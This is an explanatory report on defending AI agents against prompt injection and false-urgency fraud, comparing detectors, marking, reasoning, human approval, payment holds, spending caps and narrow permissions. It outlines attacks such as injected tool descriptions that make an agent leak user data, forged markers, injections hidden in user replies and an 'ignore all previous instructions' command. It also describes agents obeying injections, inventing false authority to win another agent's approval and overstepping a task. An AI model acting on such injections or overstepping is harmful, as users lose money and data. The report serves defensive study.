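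Employees can also help catch what the filter misses. The company that Lain and colleagues studied added a reporting button to its email program, and employees kept using it throughout the trial. About 10% of reports on simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The reports were correct 68% of the time, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Software sorted them first, so in a company of more than 21,000 employees, the IT department had to judge only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. In the last five months of the trial, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, which included 28,830 emails.

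Reports usually come too late to protect the first victim. Tolsdorf and colleagues estimated from an earlier round of 12 emails that 6.5% of recipients would fall for one within 12 hours. At that rate, 69 delivered emails would give a 99% chance of at least one victim. But most recipients will not have acted within those 12 hours, and the company can still remove the email from their inboxes.

### How injection detectors classify text

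An injection detector is the agent's counterpart to a mail filter. It is usually a small language model trained on examples of injections and harmless text, and it scores each tool output from 0 to 1 before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the surrounding software drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

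The detector DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction together with the suspicious text, and flags the text if it diverts the model from that instruction. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), this method cannot detect text that contains a false claim but no instruction. Another method looks for signs of an instruction in a language model's internal activity as the model reads the text.

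Hu and colleagues tested DataSentinel and the instruction detector on tool descriptions from their Log-To-Leak attack, which included instructions to send the user's data to a logging tool and not to skip this step. DataSentinel missed all 100 injected descriptions. The instruction detector flagged 91 of them, but it also flagged 136 of 159 harmless descriptions (85.5%). Harmless tool descriptions often include instructions on when and how to call a tool, so checking for instructions barely distinguishes them from attacks. The detector might do better on email, although business email also contains many requests.

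Other defences left GPT-4o almost as vulnerable as before. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 62.6% of runs on GitHub tasks. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text lowered the rate to 59.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 4 percentage points. With IPIGuard, which checks how tool calls depend on one another, the attack succeeded in 60.5% of runs. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o audit the descriptions first, it marked only 11% of the injected ones as unsafe, and the attack succeeded 55.4% of the time with those it allowed. They tested these defences on one model and one service, so the rates may differ on others.

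### Why false alarms matter so much

A detector's flags are useful only if a reasonable share of them are right. That share depends on how common attacks are:

share of flags that are right = (m × c) / (m × c + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of texts that are malicious, c is the share of malicious texts the detector catches, and f is its false alarm rate. Suppose that 1% of texts are malicious. For the instruction detector, the result is:

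(0.01 × 0.91) / (0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.855) ≈ 1.1%

Out of 10,000 texts, the detector would flag 91 of the 100 attacks and about 8,470 of the 9,900 harmless texts. A flagged text would therefore have a 1.1% chance of being malicious, barely higher than the 1% chance for any text.

A much better detector has the same problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacks, a detector that catches 82% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 82 attacks and 99 harmless texts, so 45% of its flags would be right. Petelka and colleagues cite an estimate that one email in 2,000 is phishing. If injections were equally rare, only about 4% of the flags would be right.

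A second check can remove many false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a first filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious texts to a language model, which takes about a second to examine each one. With 181 of 10,000 texts flagged, the second check would take about three minutes, compared with nearly three hours for all 10,000. But it could not catch the 18 attacks that the first filter missed.

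### Results for newer detectors

Some newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms, but their success depends heavily on the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated 15 detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables and programming answers. The table covers five of the detectors. The detection rates use a threshold that keeps false alarms at 1%, while the share of blocked tasks uses each detector's default threshold.

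| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked by false alarms | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00, so it would have stopped a task when nothing was wrong. It did best on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. That data also contained most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that detectors work on text that resembles their training examples in form. Horizon-Labs,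 the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had been trained on injections in documents and tool outputs.

Results on web pages can be much worse. In one test in *WebAgentGuard* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 caught only about 2% of the attacks on web agents.

Even the high detection rates are weak evidence that filters catch urgent messages, because these benchmarks hardly test urgency. Liu took the τ-bench attacks from InjecAgent, so Horizon-Labs' perfect score there shows that it can recognise plain commands in product names, which look quite different from a supplier's polite email with a deadline.

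### Is urgency a useful warning sign?

A filter that relied on urgency would miss most phishing. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) found urgency cues, such as deadlines and expiry dates, in only 35% of the phishing emails it examined. About 80% of those urgent emails also contained threatening language.

The usefulness of urgency as a warning sign also depends on how many honest emails are urgent. For illustration, if 20% of honest emails were urgent and 1% of all emails were malicious, an urgent email would have a 1.7% chance of being malicious. If 35% of honest emails were urgent, an urgent email would be no more likely to be malicious than any other. The share might well be close to 35% in an office that handles invoices, deliveries and payroll.

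People also have trouble using urgency as a warning sign. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of readers' reactions to phishing emails, 52.4% of the comments that took a positive or negative view of urgency or pressure were positive. Some readers thought a deadline made an email more realistic, while others found it suspicious. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) counted six features associated with phishing, including urgent language, links and attachments. Each additional feature in an honest email reduced readers' odds of judging it correctly by about 32%.

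Obvious alarm words are easier to filter than deadlines, but they may also be less useful to attackers. In Tolsdorf and colleagues' earlier round, words such as "immediately" and "soon" raised login attempts by 2.9 percentage points. Adding the German words for "attention" and "important" had no significant effect, perhaps because employees already recognised them as a warning sign. This comparison is tentative because it rests on only 12 emails, but it suggests that a filter for alarm words could remove the crudest messages and miss the more effective ones.

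Urgency may be more informative in combination with other features. A deadline is ordinary in a newsletter but more suspicious when it comes with new bank details from an unfamiliar address. A detector could learn such combinations, but its training examples would need to include legitimate urgent requests so that it doesn't block similar ones.

### Can a filter recognise a false claim?

OpenAI argues that filters usually fail against fully developed attacks because detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, the text of the supplier's email does not show whether the supplier has really changed banks or whether the payment run is this afternoon. An honest supplier could send the same words, so even a perfect reader could not tell from the text alone whether the email is an attack.

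A detector could avoid this problem by checking whether the text requests something the user did not, which doesn't require establishing whether the deadline is real. Liu tested this by giving two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool output. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors. The prompt also told the models not to flag ordinary requests between people. That exception is necessary for reading email, but it would probably cover a fraudulent request for new bank details. Comparing the text with the user's request also helps less if the user has told the agent to handle whatever suppliers need.

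Filters are still worth having because many attackers will send the same crude command to thousands of agents, and a detector like Horizon-Labs could stop most of these messages with few false alarms. Liu recommends using detectors alongside defences that limit what the agent can do, and cautions that an attacker who targets a particular detector would lower every detection rate in the study. False claims do not always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

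### Marking untrusted text

Marking treats all outside text the same way, so it does not depend on anyone recognising an attack. The best-known method, spotlighting, resembles the "external" label on email. *RAISED* (2026) describes its simplest form. The operator states in the system prompt that tool outputs will appear between two special markers and that the model must not follow instructions inside them. Software then puts the markers around every tool output. Other versions encode the text or insert a special character throughout it.

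In its original evaluation, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Its developers noted that an attacker who knows a fixed marker can forge it, for example by closing the marked passage early and continuing as if the next words came from the user. *No More, No Less* (2026) makes forgery harder by choosing a new random marker for each run.

Even unforgeable markers would not be enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that marking protects an agent only if the model respects the marks. The proof covers any marking method that always gives different texts different marked versions. For any way a model could react to unmarked text, some possible model reacts the same way to the marked version, so marking alone guarantees no protection. This worst-case result does not show how often real models ignore the marks.

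In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) measured this for injections that imitate professional writing. One example is a fake analyst's comment meant to make the model rate a risky fund as low risk. The table shows how often such attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
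| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Repeating the user's task | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety filter | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Rewriting the document in neutral language | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Spotlighting helped only Claude Haiku, and the drop from 13 successful injections in 90 trials to 6 could be due to chance. It worked much better on Gemini against a blunt command to ignore all previous instructions, cutting the success rate from 38.9% to 11.1%. Spotlighting may therefore help a model reject an obvious command without making it less likely to act on a plausible statement.

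Rewriting the document was the most effective defence for every model. Pai attributes this to the loss of authoritative phrasing, since the rewritten text keeps the facts but drops the pressure towards a certain conclusion. Rewriting might work less well on a deadline, because a faithful rewrite of the supplier's email would still mention that the bank details have to change before this afternoon's payment run, which the user may need to know. Pai's attacks also tried to change a conclusion, not to trigger an action such as a payment, so the rates may not carry over to agents that use tools.

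### Agents that report suspicious messages

An agent could also report a suspicious message to a shared service, which would then warn or protect other agents. Researchers do not seem to have tested this, but results for employees suggest how it might work. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees of a company, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. Agents could report every suspicious message without getting tired. Even an agent that noticed the fraud too late could help others. In 1Password's test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a lookalike address after submitting the password, and reporting it then might have protected other agents.

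Agents have less time to benefit from a warning, though. Employees' reports are useful because most colleagues have not yet acted on the email, but many agents may process a message within seconds of receiving it. A shared warning service would protect these agents only if the attack arrived in waves or the agents waited before taking risky actions.

Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so they might all obey a message that none of them reports. A shared defence would work better with several different models or detectors.

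Agents could also overwhelm the service with false reports if they relied on a detector like the one that flagged 85.5% of harmless descriptions. The company in Lain and colleagues' trial handled mistaken reports by having software check them before its staff did, and agents' reports would need a similar check. Attackers could get agents to report a genuine supplier, or evade the system by rewording each message so that a report on one does not match the others.

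## Does pausing, reasoning or checking with someone else help?

Checking with someone else can help an agent more than pausing or reasoning, because it can show whether a request is genuine. But a check fails if the attacker can influence the answer, or if the user approves whatever the agent proposes. A pause protects an agent only if someone uses the time to check. More reasoning makes some models harder to deceive and others easier.

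Security advice for people is usually to stop, think, and confirm a request through a channel they already know. These steps work in different ways, so an agent may benefit from one but not another.

### Forced delays and payment holds

Even a short delay can help people. *Human-Centered Phishing Susceptibility* (2022), a review of phishing research, describes software that made people wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. The wait made them less susceptible to phishing, but it also took up some of their working time.

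A delay may help by giving people time to read. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) compared how long participants read a phishing email before clicking its link, depending on whether they then entered their credentials. When the email imitated a Google document notice, those who entered their credentials had read for 3 seconds, and those who did not had read for 7. When the email showed a legitimate-looking address, the figures were 6 and 16 seconds. Reading time made no significant difference for an email that was easy to detect. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and careful people may read for longer anyway, so this result is weak evidence that waiting causes better decisions.

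Banks use much longer delays. UK payment firms can delay a suspicious payment by up to four business days, according to guidance from the FCA, the country's financial regulator. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the next business day, and must delay no longer than necessary. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* says the delay is partly meant to "break the spell" of the fraudster.

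National loss figures do not show whether these holds work. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, the first full year of the new power. But Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimated that such fraud had fallen by £73 million a year since October 2024, when banks had to start reimbursing victims. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because one is based on when victims report scams and the other on when the scams happen. Frontier Economics also did not evaluate the law on delayed payments.

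Singapore introduced a more automatic hold in October 2025. If more than half the money in an account holding at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours, the bank may hold further transfers for 24 hours or reject them. Raymond See, who works on scams at the bank DBS, calls the hold a "cognitive break" in NTU's *To fight scams, banks and the authorities now have more control* (2025), reprinted from the broadcaster CNA. He says quite a few customers call back within the 24 hours to cancel the transfer, including some who had argued with the bank.

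See doesn't say how many such customers there were, and the number can't be worked out from Singapore's total scam losses. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports that losses fell from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million a year later. But the police also shut down tens of thousands of phone lines and websites used by scammers, and banks' measures had already prevented S$78 million in losses in the seven months to July 2025.

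A hold also misses fraud that stays below its threshold. One man told CNA he lost almost S$165,000 to a fake investment over two months, in transfers that started at S$500 and grew to S$20,000. Most of those transfers would probably not have taken half the money in his account in a day.

A pause helps an agent only if new information arrives in the meantime. A bank customer can calm down overnight or talk to a friend, but a model that rereads the same supplier's email tomorrow is about as likely to obey it. During the pause, though, the user might notice the pending change of bank details, or another company might report the same email, perhaps within minutes.

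### Does more reasoning protect a model?

A developer can give a reasoning model more time to think by letting it write more before it acts. An early study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), found that more reasoning made a variety of attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini less successful, in many cases reducing their success to nearly zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist those attacks. They also report important exceptions to the finding.

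*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in openly available models. Each test combined a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction planted in the data. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit of one model, QwQ-32B, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. They attribute this mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. With more reasoning, the model had more opportunity to apply that rule.

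Later results are mixed. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen-Flash easier to attack in nearly every setting. According to summaries in *Prompt Injection Robustness* and VentureBeat, reasoning slightly helped in some of Anthropic's tests and slightly hurt in others.

| Model | Test | Attack success with little or no reasoning | With more reasoning |
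|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Unrelated instruction in data | about 65% | about 25% |
| Qwen-Flash | Simulated banking | 33.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Flash | Simulated office | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Operating a computer | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing, with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% |

The researchers suggest that the Qwen-Flash result arose because reasoning made the model better at carrying out complex planted goals but no better at recognising them as attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which studied models that process images as well as text, found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust. Both explanations imply that reasoning amplifies what the model has already learned.

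An agent can recognise that an email contains an unexpected instruction and still talk itself into following it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of the runs where it resisted.

Longer reasoning carries another risk if the agent can call tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues point out that every extra token is another chance to produce something harmful. If each token had a 0.01% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000. In one test, the share of runs in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the planted task fell from about 90% to under 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. This matters little if the model corrects itself before it acts, but a tool call made during the reasoning may already have changed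 the supplier's record.

Reasoning models also give in to pressure from users. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had users falsely tell three such models that their answers were wrong. Accuracy fell by 25% to 29% on average, and by more than 53% on a set of questions the researchers had selected for difficulty. Reasoning therefore does not make a model immune to manipulation, but the study does not show that it makes models more susceptible, because all three were reasoning models. There is also limited evidence for Cuvin and colleagues' suggestion that longer reasoning increases susceptibility to dark patterns.

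The choice of model matters more than the amount of reasoning. In the browser tests that VentureBeat describes, with reasoning on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

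None of these experiments isolated the effect of a false deadline. Reasoning could help an agent remember that a supplier's email has no authority, or lead it to look up the date of the payment run. But reasoning about the email alone cannot establish whether the supplier has changed banks.

### Checking through an independent channel

Independent verification means checking a request through a channel that the message did not supply. Under a call-back rule, for example, an accounts clerk who receives a supplier's new bank details by email phones the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, not the one in the email. The clerk does not have to judge whether the email looks genuine or whether its deadline is real. Some employees in Caputo and colleagues' trial protected themselves similarly by opening the timecard website themselves instead of clicking the link.

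Fraudsters get around checks by supplying the person who confirms the story. Chua describes callers in Singapore who pose as bank staff and ask about a suspicious transaction. When the victim denies making it, the caller transfers them to an accomplice posing as a police officer or another official. The victim may then feel that a second institution has confirmed the problem. Scams that impersonated officials cost victims S$90.8 million in the first half of 2026. The Association of Banks in Singapore tells customers that banks never transfer calls to the police.

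A bank or the police can also start the check. AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) describes a two-month operation in which the police and four banks sent more than 27,000 text messages to over 15,000 customers. The police say the operation disrupted more than 900 scam attempts and prevented losses of over S$35 million. The estimate has no comparison group, but it suggests that an outside warning can reach people who are already following a fraudster's instructions.

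An agent could first compare the bank details in the supplier's email with a stored supplier record. A mismatch shows that the details have changed but not whether the change is legitimate, since a supplier that really has moved banks would also produce one. The old phone number in the record is more useful, because the agent or its user can call it to ask about the change independently of the email. Replying to the supplier's usual email address is a weaker check, because an attacker who has broken into that mailbox can answer.

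The record must also be protected from the attacker. If an earlier injection led the agent to change the supplier's phone number, a later call-back would go to the attacker. The agent's permissions therefore need to prevent it from changing the record in response to an email.

### Asking the user can open another route

When an agent asks the user for a missing detail, the reply can carry an injection. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, tested ten models on 728 scenarios built on AgentDojo. In one version, the user's request was complete and the injection arrived in an ordinary tool output. In the other, the researchers removed one necessary detail, such as a date or a recipient, so the agent had to ask for it. The reply contained the detail and the injection.

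| Model | Attack success through tool output | Attack success through the reply |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

The injection success rate stayed near zero for Claude Opus 4.7 in both versions, so models can avoid this weakness. In most other models, the reply itself seems to have been the main cause. When the injection stayed in an ordinary tool output, having to ask a question raised the success rate by only 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points for the Gemini models and lowered it for DeepSeek and Qwen models. An agent expects a reply it asked for to be useful, which probably makes a planted instruction look like part of the answer.

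The attacker still needs to get text into the user's reply. *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026) explains that this text could come from a document the user consults, or from software that passes messages between user and agent. For instance, the agent might ask which account to pay, and the user might paste a paragraph from the fraudulent email. A product where the user types a short answer directly is less exposed.

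In ASPI, a filter for suspicious text cut the injection success rate from 35.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 24.3% to 12.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Limiting the tools available for the next step cut it to 23.9% and 19.3%, respectively. Sehwag and colleagues think their rates are probably underestimates, because real conversations can involve several questions and longer answers. An operator could make injection harder by having the user choose between stored accounts instead of writing a reply, but ASPI did not test this.

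### Users who approve by habit

Asking the user to approve an action gives no protection if the user always says yes, even when the question contains no injected text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many permission prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the percentage alone does not show that users are careless.

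A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The website Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, with no decline over time. Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in the result. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people look more closely when the agent asks rarely and the request is substantial.

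Real urgency can make users less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. If an agent repeats a false deadline in its request for approval, the deadline could therefore influence the user even if it did not influence the agent.

Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

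People outside the software industry also approve many unnecessary actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. When a model handled the routine actions and asked only about the rest, people allowed 46%, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. People who had written their own rules allowed 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

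Nearly everyone allowed one helpful-looking action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without it, the rates above fall to about 32%, 40% and 61%. None of the actions was an attack, so Yan's results show how readily people accept extra actions, not how often they approve fraud.

The information in the approval prompt makes a large difference to whether a human check helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted note led it to attach the full invoice data. The final request named an approved recipient and an ordinary file, so nothing in it looked wrong.

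| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is unclear whether rearranging the information also helped, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, and people may be less alert in an office where such requests are rare.

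Users are even worse at noticing that the agent itself has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had manipulated, and only 8.6% noticed a problem. The researchers suggest that people who have delegated a task ask whether it is done rather than whether it is safe. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make the facts easy to verify. For the supplier's request, such a warning could show the old and new account numbers next to the stored phone number.

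Another agent could do the checking without getting tired, but it can also accept false claims. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to get another's approval, in one case by inventing a binding order from a data protection officer. The second agent approved in 40% to 44% of conversations that contained a false claim and in 27% of those that did not. The false claims may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random. A second agent is not an independent check if its only source of facts is the first agent's account.

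### When should an agent hold an action?

Checking everything would annoy users and teach them to approve by habit, so an agent needs a rule for choosing what to hold. A simple one compares the expected loss from fraud with the cost of waiting:

hold if p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the request is fraudulent, L is the loss if the agent complies, and c is the cost of the delay, including the time someone spends checking. For a $20,000 payment and a delay that costs $50, the threshold is:

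50 / 20,000 = 0.25%

The agent should therefore hold the payment if the chance of fraud is more than 1 in 400. Petelka and colleagues cite an estimate that one email in 2,000 is phishing. At that rate, the expected loss from an average email would be $10, too little to justify a hold. But a request to send $20,000 to a new account is probably much riskier than an average email, so it could easily pass the threshold even without urgent wording.

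This calculation assumes that checking always exposes the fraud. If it does so with probability d, the threshold becomes c / (d × L). People using Hossain and colleagues' best prompt rejected about 76% of unsafe actions, which would raise the threshold to 0.33%. A tired reviewer who catches only 5% of them would raise it to 5%. At a threshold that high, this kind of check is rarely worth doing, but the payment is no safer, so the operator should find a better check, such as a call to the supplier.

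An attacker can also exploit the rule by inventing a high cost of delay. If the attacker claims in the email that late payment will cost the company $1,000, and the agent accepts this figure, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 5%. The agent should therefore take the cost of delay from a source the attacker does not control, such as the supplier's contract or the user's calendar.

### Messages that really are urgent

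Some deadlines are real, and holds cause problems for honest people. finews.asia's *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards* notes that the new holds could delay share purchases. Fintech News Singapore describes complaints from bank customers, including one about a hold on transfers to the customer's own account at another bank. In the UK, Frontier Economics found that fraud controls had made some payments, mainly risky ones, slower or more difficult, but it found little evidence of wider harm.

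Banks reduce the disruption from payment holds by deciding in advance which payments can go through. Singapore's holds exempt recurring payments and bills, and customers can verify an urgent transfer with the bank. An operator could similarly let an agent pay a known supplier at its existing account without a check, and require one only for a new account. An honest supplier with a real deadline would still get paid on time at the existing account. If that account has closed, the check is still needed, and the deadline is a reason to phone the supplier sooner.

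In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose an agent manages a building, and a message from a tenant reports a burst pipe and asks it to shut off the water. If the report is false, the shutdown costs $100 in inconvenience. If it is true, an hour's delay causes $5,000 of damage. When fraud is a serious possibility, the rule needs a small correction, because a delay costs nothing if the message is false:

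hold if p × L > (1 − p) × c

The threshold is then 5,000 / 5,100, or about 98%. The agent should shut off the water immediately and check afterwards, unless it is almost certain that the report is false. If the same message asks for a $2,000 deposit to a plumber's new account, the agent should treat that as a separate request, which can wait until someone has spoken to the plumber.

An agent should not skip its checks whenever a message mentions an emergency, because attackers would then mention one every time. Dispatching emergency services was the only goal that Wu and Lim's unoptimised attacks reliably achieved, and a false dispatch could take help away from someone who needs it. If lives may be at risk and the agent cannot verify the report, it can immediately alert a person who can. That person should see where the report came from and what the agent has not confirmed, so that they can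 rule out a false alarm with a phone call and delay the response to a real emergency by only a few minutes.

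## Which safeguards still work when the agent has been deceived?

Limits that software enforces outside the model still work when an agent is deceived by a false deadline, because they do not depend on the agent's judgment. A refund cap, a missing permission or a plan fixed in advance can prevent a harmful action or reduce the harm it does. But these limits do not stop an agent from repeating a false claim to its user, and the strictest designs prevent it from finishing many ordinary tasks.

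Organisations train employees to recognise fraud, but they also expect that someone will eventually fall for it, so they limit what one deceived person can do. OpenAI recommends making an agent subject to the same controls as a human worker would be in its position.

### Spending limits

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker whose employer uses software to limit the refunds any customer can get, because some customers will lie convincingly. The same limit works for an agent.

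Suppose attackers make 100 false refund claims, the agent believes 25% of them, and the software caps each refund at $50:

expected loss = 100 × 0.25 × $50 = $1,250

If the average false claim were for $400 and there were no cap, the expected loss would be $10,000. To reduce it to $1,250 by training alone, the developer would have to cut the share of false claims the agent believes from 25% to about 3%. The cap also works against lies that the training did not cover.

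The 25% success rate is an average, and the actual rate could be much higher on some days. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a convincing story might succeed in all 100 attempts. The company would then lose $5,000, the most the cap allows for 100 refunds. But the cap does not limit the number of attempts, and 10,000 attempts at a 25% success rate would cost $125,000. The company could add a daily limit on all refunds, although attackers could then use it up and leave honest customers waiting for a human. Honest customers owed more than $50 would have to wait even without a daily limit.

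A spending limit does little against the request to change the supplier's bank details, because the change itself moves no money and the later payments to the attacker may be of normal size. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In this case, the company needs a rule about changing supplier records as well as one about payments.

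### Narrow access and protected passwords

Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the access they need for their work. A receptionist can read the company calendar but cannot change the payroll. An operator can restrict an agent more narrowly, by task instead of by job. An agent summarizing the inbox needs to read email but not to edit supplier records, even if the same user has it edit them on other days. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own short-lived credentials, which work only for a specific system and action.

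Permission to use a tool doesn't cover everything the tool can do. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise this as a new commitment and ask a manager. A conventional program would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. An agent may decide that the renewal helps with its task, and an approaching expiry date makes that conclusion easier to reach.

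Recent models respect explicit limits well in some tests. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models under four kinds of pressure, including urgency in the form of a cost of delay. Each model carried out none of the 100 actions its authorisation ruled out and at least 137 of the 142 it allowed. But zero failures in 100 independent trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the four pressures did not include a forged authorisation. An agent without write access to supplier records cannot change them, even if it is deceived into trying.

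Software can also work out the necessary access from the user's request, and a defence called Progent restricts the agent's tool calls this way. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent against injections that a language model kept rewriting based on which ones succeeded. These injections worked 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini and 7.7% of the time with Progent. Progent also reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed, by up to 7 percentage points.

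A deceived person can type a password into a fake website. Security keys and passkeys address this by tying each login to the real site's address. The browser passes the address of the current site to the key, and if the address is wrong, the key gives no response that would work on the real site. This protection holds even if the person fully believes the fake page.

A separate program can store the agent's password and fill it in only at the correct address. OpenAI recommends keeping long-lived credentials outside the text the model can read. This arrangement would have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from submitting a real password to a lookalike page in 1Password's test. However, it protects only the login, so an agent that has signed in to the company's real accounting system can still enter an attacker's account number there.

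### Approval by more than one agent

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment, so that a fraudster has to deceive both. They also compare the payment with records that the person requesting it does not control, such as the purchase order and the delivery receipt.

An operator could require several agents to approve a payment. But if the agents share a model, a message that deceives one is likely to deceive the others, and different models may still fail together if they all read the same forged email. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure a group's resilience by how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough approvers:

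resilience = the smallest number of faults that together reach enough approvers to authorise the action

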